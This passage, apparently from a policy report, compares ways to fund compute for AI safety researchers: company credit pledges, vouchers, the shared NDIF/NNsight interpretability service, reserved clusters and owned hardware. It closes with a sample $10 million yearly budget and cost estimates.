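On 8 October the White House announced $2.4 billion in pledges for the mission from 11 companies. The Vanguard USA's *Genesis Mission gets $2.4B in compute credits from 11 firms* lists $100 million from Amp and nothing from National Compute, so the Amp pledge is probably the National Compute pledge under another of Midha's company names. Nvidia pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. The announcement gave no delivery period, no division between agencies and no method for valuing the credits.

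As with Nvidia's British pledge, the amount of computing is unclear because the prices are missing. $100 million buys 17.7 million B200-hours at $5.65 an hour but 11.8 million at $8.50. A company that donates credits at its list price also gives up less than the stated amount, since the list price includes its profit.

National Compute's donation is somewhere between a provider credit and a voucher. Researchers can use hardware from several suppliers, but only through the company that issued the credits, which chooses the suppliers and sets the prices. A public issuer could also pool several suppliers but leave those decisions to an independent broker.

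It is also unclear how much of the donation could support safety research. The Genesis Mission covers energy, health and other sciences, and FedScoop's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* describes its consortium as a place for government and companies to work together. National Compute's Grid Defense programme is more relevant, since it gives government agencies an AI agent to test models before deciding whether to use them. According to Antena 3, students and academics with university email addresses can also request access. The company offers each public-sector user $100 in credits, which would buy about 14 hours on a B200 at $7.30 an hour.

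### Shared models with open internals

Interpretability researchers often need a very large model for only a few seconds at a time. They run a short text through it, examine the result for an hour and then run another. If each researcher rents a server and loads a separate copy of the model, most of the servers' chips sit idle.

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) avoids this by letting many people use one copy of a model. Northeastern University developed it with an NSF-funded computing cluster at the University of Illinois, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. As Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) explain in *NNsight and NDIF*, a researcher uses a Python package called NNsight to specify which internal values to record or change. NNsight turns these instructions into an "intervention graph", a description of the operations to perform while the model runs. NDIF performs these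 operations on a model it has already loaded and sends back the results.

Unlike an ordinary API, NDIF gives a researcher access to the model's internal activity. She could record how a layer responds to a deceptive answer, alter that response and see whether the answer changes. The project's web page, *NNsight and NDIF*, describes how NDIF can split a large model across several GPUs and apply her changes to all the parts.

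NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists models including Llama-3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, and says that users can deploy others on demand. These include checkpoints, versions of a model saved during training, which would help someone studying when deception first appears. According to NDIF, the hosted models are open to the public and require only a free key.

The savings from sharing depend on how many people use each copy of a model. At two bytes per parameter, a 405-billion-parameter model takes up 810 gigabytes, more than four B200s can hold, so this comparison uses an eight-chip server. A researcher who rents one on demand for 40 hours a week, 48 weeks a year, pays about $112,000. A shared server that runs all year at the bulk price costs about $396,000, roughly 3.5 times as much, so sharing is cheaper with four or more regular users.

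If the $10 million funder spent $1 million on five software engineers and the rest on servers, it could keep 21 copies running. If five researchers shared each copy, the service would support 105 people, compared with about 85 under vouchers. If ten shared each copy, it would support 210. If only two researchers were interested in a model, renting it separately would be cheaper.

The design doesn't suit every experiment on model internals. In the interpretability study described earlier, each model produced about 100 terabytes of recorded activity. Sending that to a researcher's computer over a one-gigabit connection would take more than nine days, so she would need storage and chips next to the service to train her autoencoders. Fully retraining a model also requires a separate copy, since changing the shared parameters would disrupt everyone else's work.

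Users may also have to wait for one another. *eDIF* (2025), which describes a European version built on the same design, reports that this version handles requests in the order they arrive, so one long job can delay many short ones unless the operator sets limits.

The same technology could, in principle, open closed models to limited inspection. *NDIF resilient ecosystem* presents NNsight as a way to probe and customise a model without taking custody of its parameters. A developer could run its own model behind such a system and let approved researchers study deception inside it. Money alone wouldn't secure this access, because the developer would still have to agree to it and prevent users from reconstructing the parameters from what they record. The developer would also see every experiment.

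### Choosing and combining designs

The five designs suit different projects, and a change in the rental market can make one more attractive than another.

| Design | Research it suits best | Market conditions that favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Vouchers | Tests of closed models; short studies on one chip or server | Many competing providers, chips available at short notice, steady or falling prices |
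| Cash grants | Projects that also need engineers, data or storage | Chips are easy to rent, but skilled people are scarce |
| Owned cluster | Confidential work; steady use of open-weight models for years | Rents are high compared with purchase prices and likely to stay there |
| Reserved block | Planned experiments that need many linked chips | Providers favour large customers, and researchers can fill the block |
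| Shared service | Reading and changing the internals of large open-weight models | Large servers are expensive, and many researchers want the same models |

India's government subsidises researchers' and start-ups' use of privately owned GPUs and plans to own the machines for its own sensitive work, according to The Indian Express' *India’s GPU capacity may triple to 100,000 by 2026-end*. The subsidised scheme offers more than 38,000 GPUs at about 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour, Singh reports in *India's AI compute race*.

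Singh also describes a dispute about how to share the chips. Omprakash Subbarao of the Indian Institute of Science's research and development company warned that allocating them first come, first served would favour institutions with experienced proposal writers. He would give researchers working on safety or multilingual language processing a basic allocation with little paperwork. Hari Balaji of the consultancy EY India would instead concentrate the chips on a few strong teams, because building the most advanced models requires scale. Both approaches can work if the issuer separates small experiments from large ones.

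A safety funder with $10 million a year could divide it like this:

| Part of the scheme | Yearly budget | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Vouchers | $3.7 million | For example, 90 evaluations of closed models at $20,400 each and 253,000 B200-hours |
| Reserved cluster | $3.2 million | 64 linked B200s all year |
| Shared service | $1.6 million | Three large open-weight models and two engineers |
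| Cash grants | $1 million | Engineering, data, storage and unusual equipment |
| Administration | $0.5 million | One broker and one application process |

Vouchers get the largest share because closed models are the biggest gap in existing support. The reserved cluster serves experiments that a small customer can't run elsewhere. The funder could pay NDIF to host more models instead of building a rival service. It wouldn't buy chips at first, since some researchers can already apply for time on the NAIRR's public clusters, and $10 million a year is too little to build a large cluster quickly.

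Applicants would describe their experiment once, and the broker would suggest the cheapest part of the scheme that could run it. Researchers could still spend a voucher elsewhere. If they consistently use less than 77% of the reserved hours, the broker should reserve a smaller block and move the money into vouchers.

If the cluster stays full, the funder should consider buying one. Reserving a B200 at $5.65 an hour costs about $49,500 a year, while powering and staffing one the funder owns costs $3,750. The saving would repay the $104,000 purchase price of each B200 in about 2.3 years, or 3.7 years if rents fell by 35%, so the funder should buy only if it expects to need the chips for at least 3.7 years.
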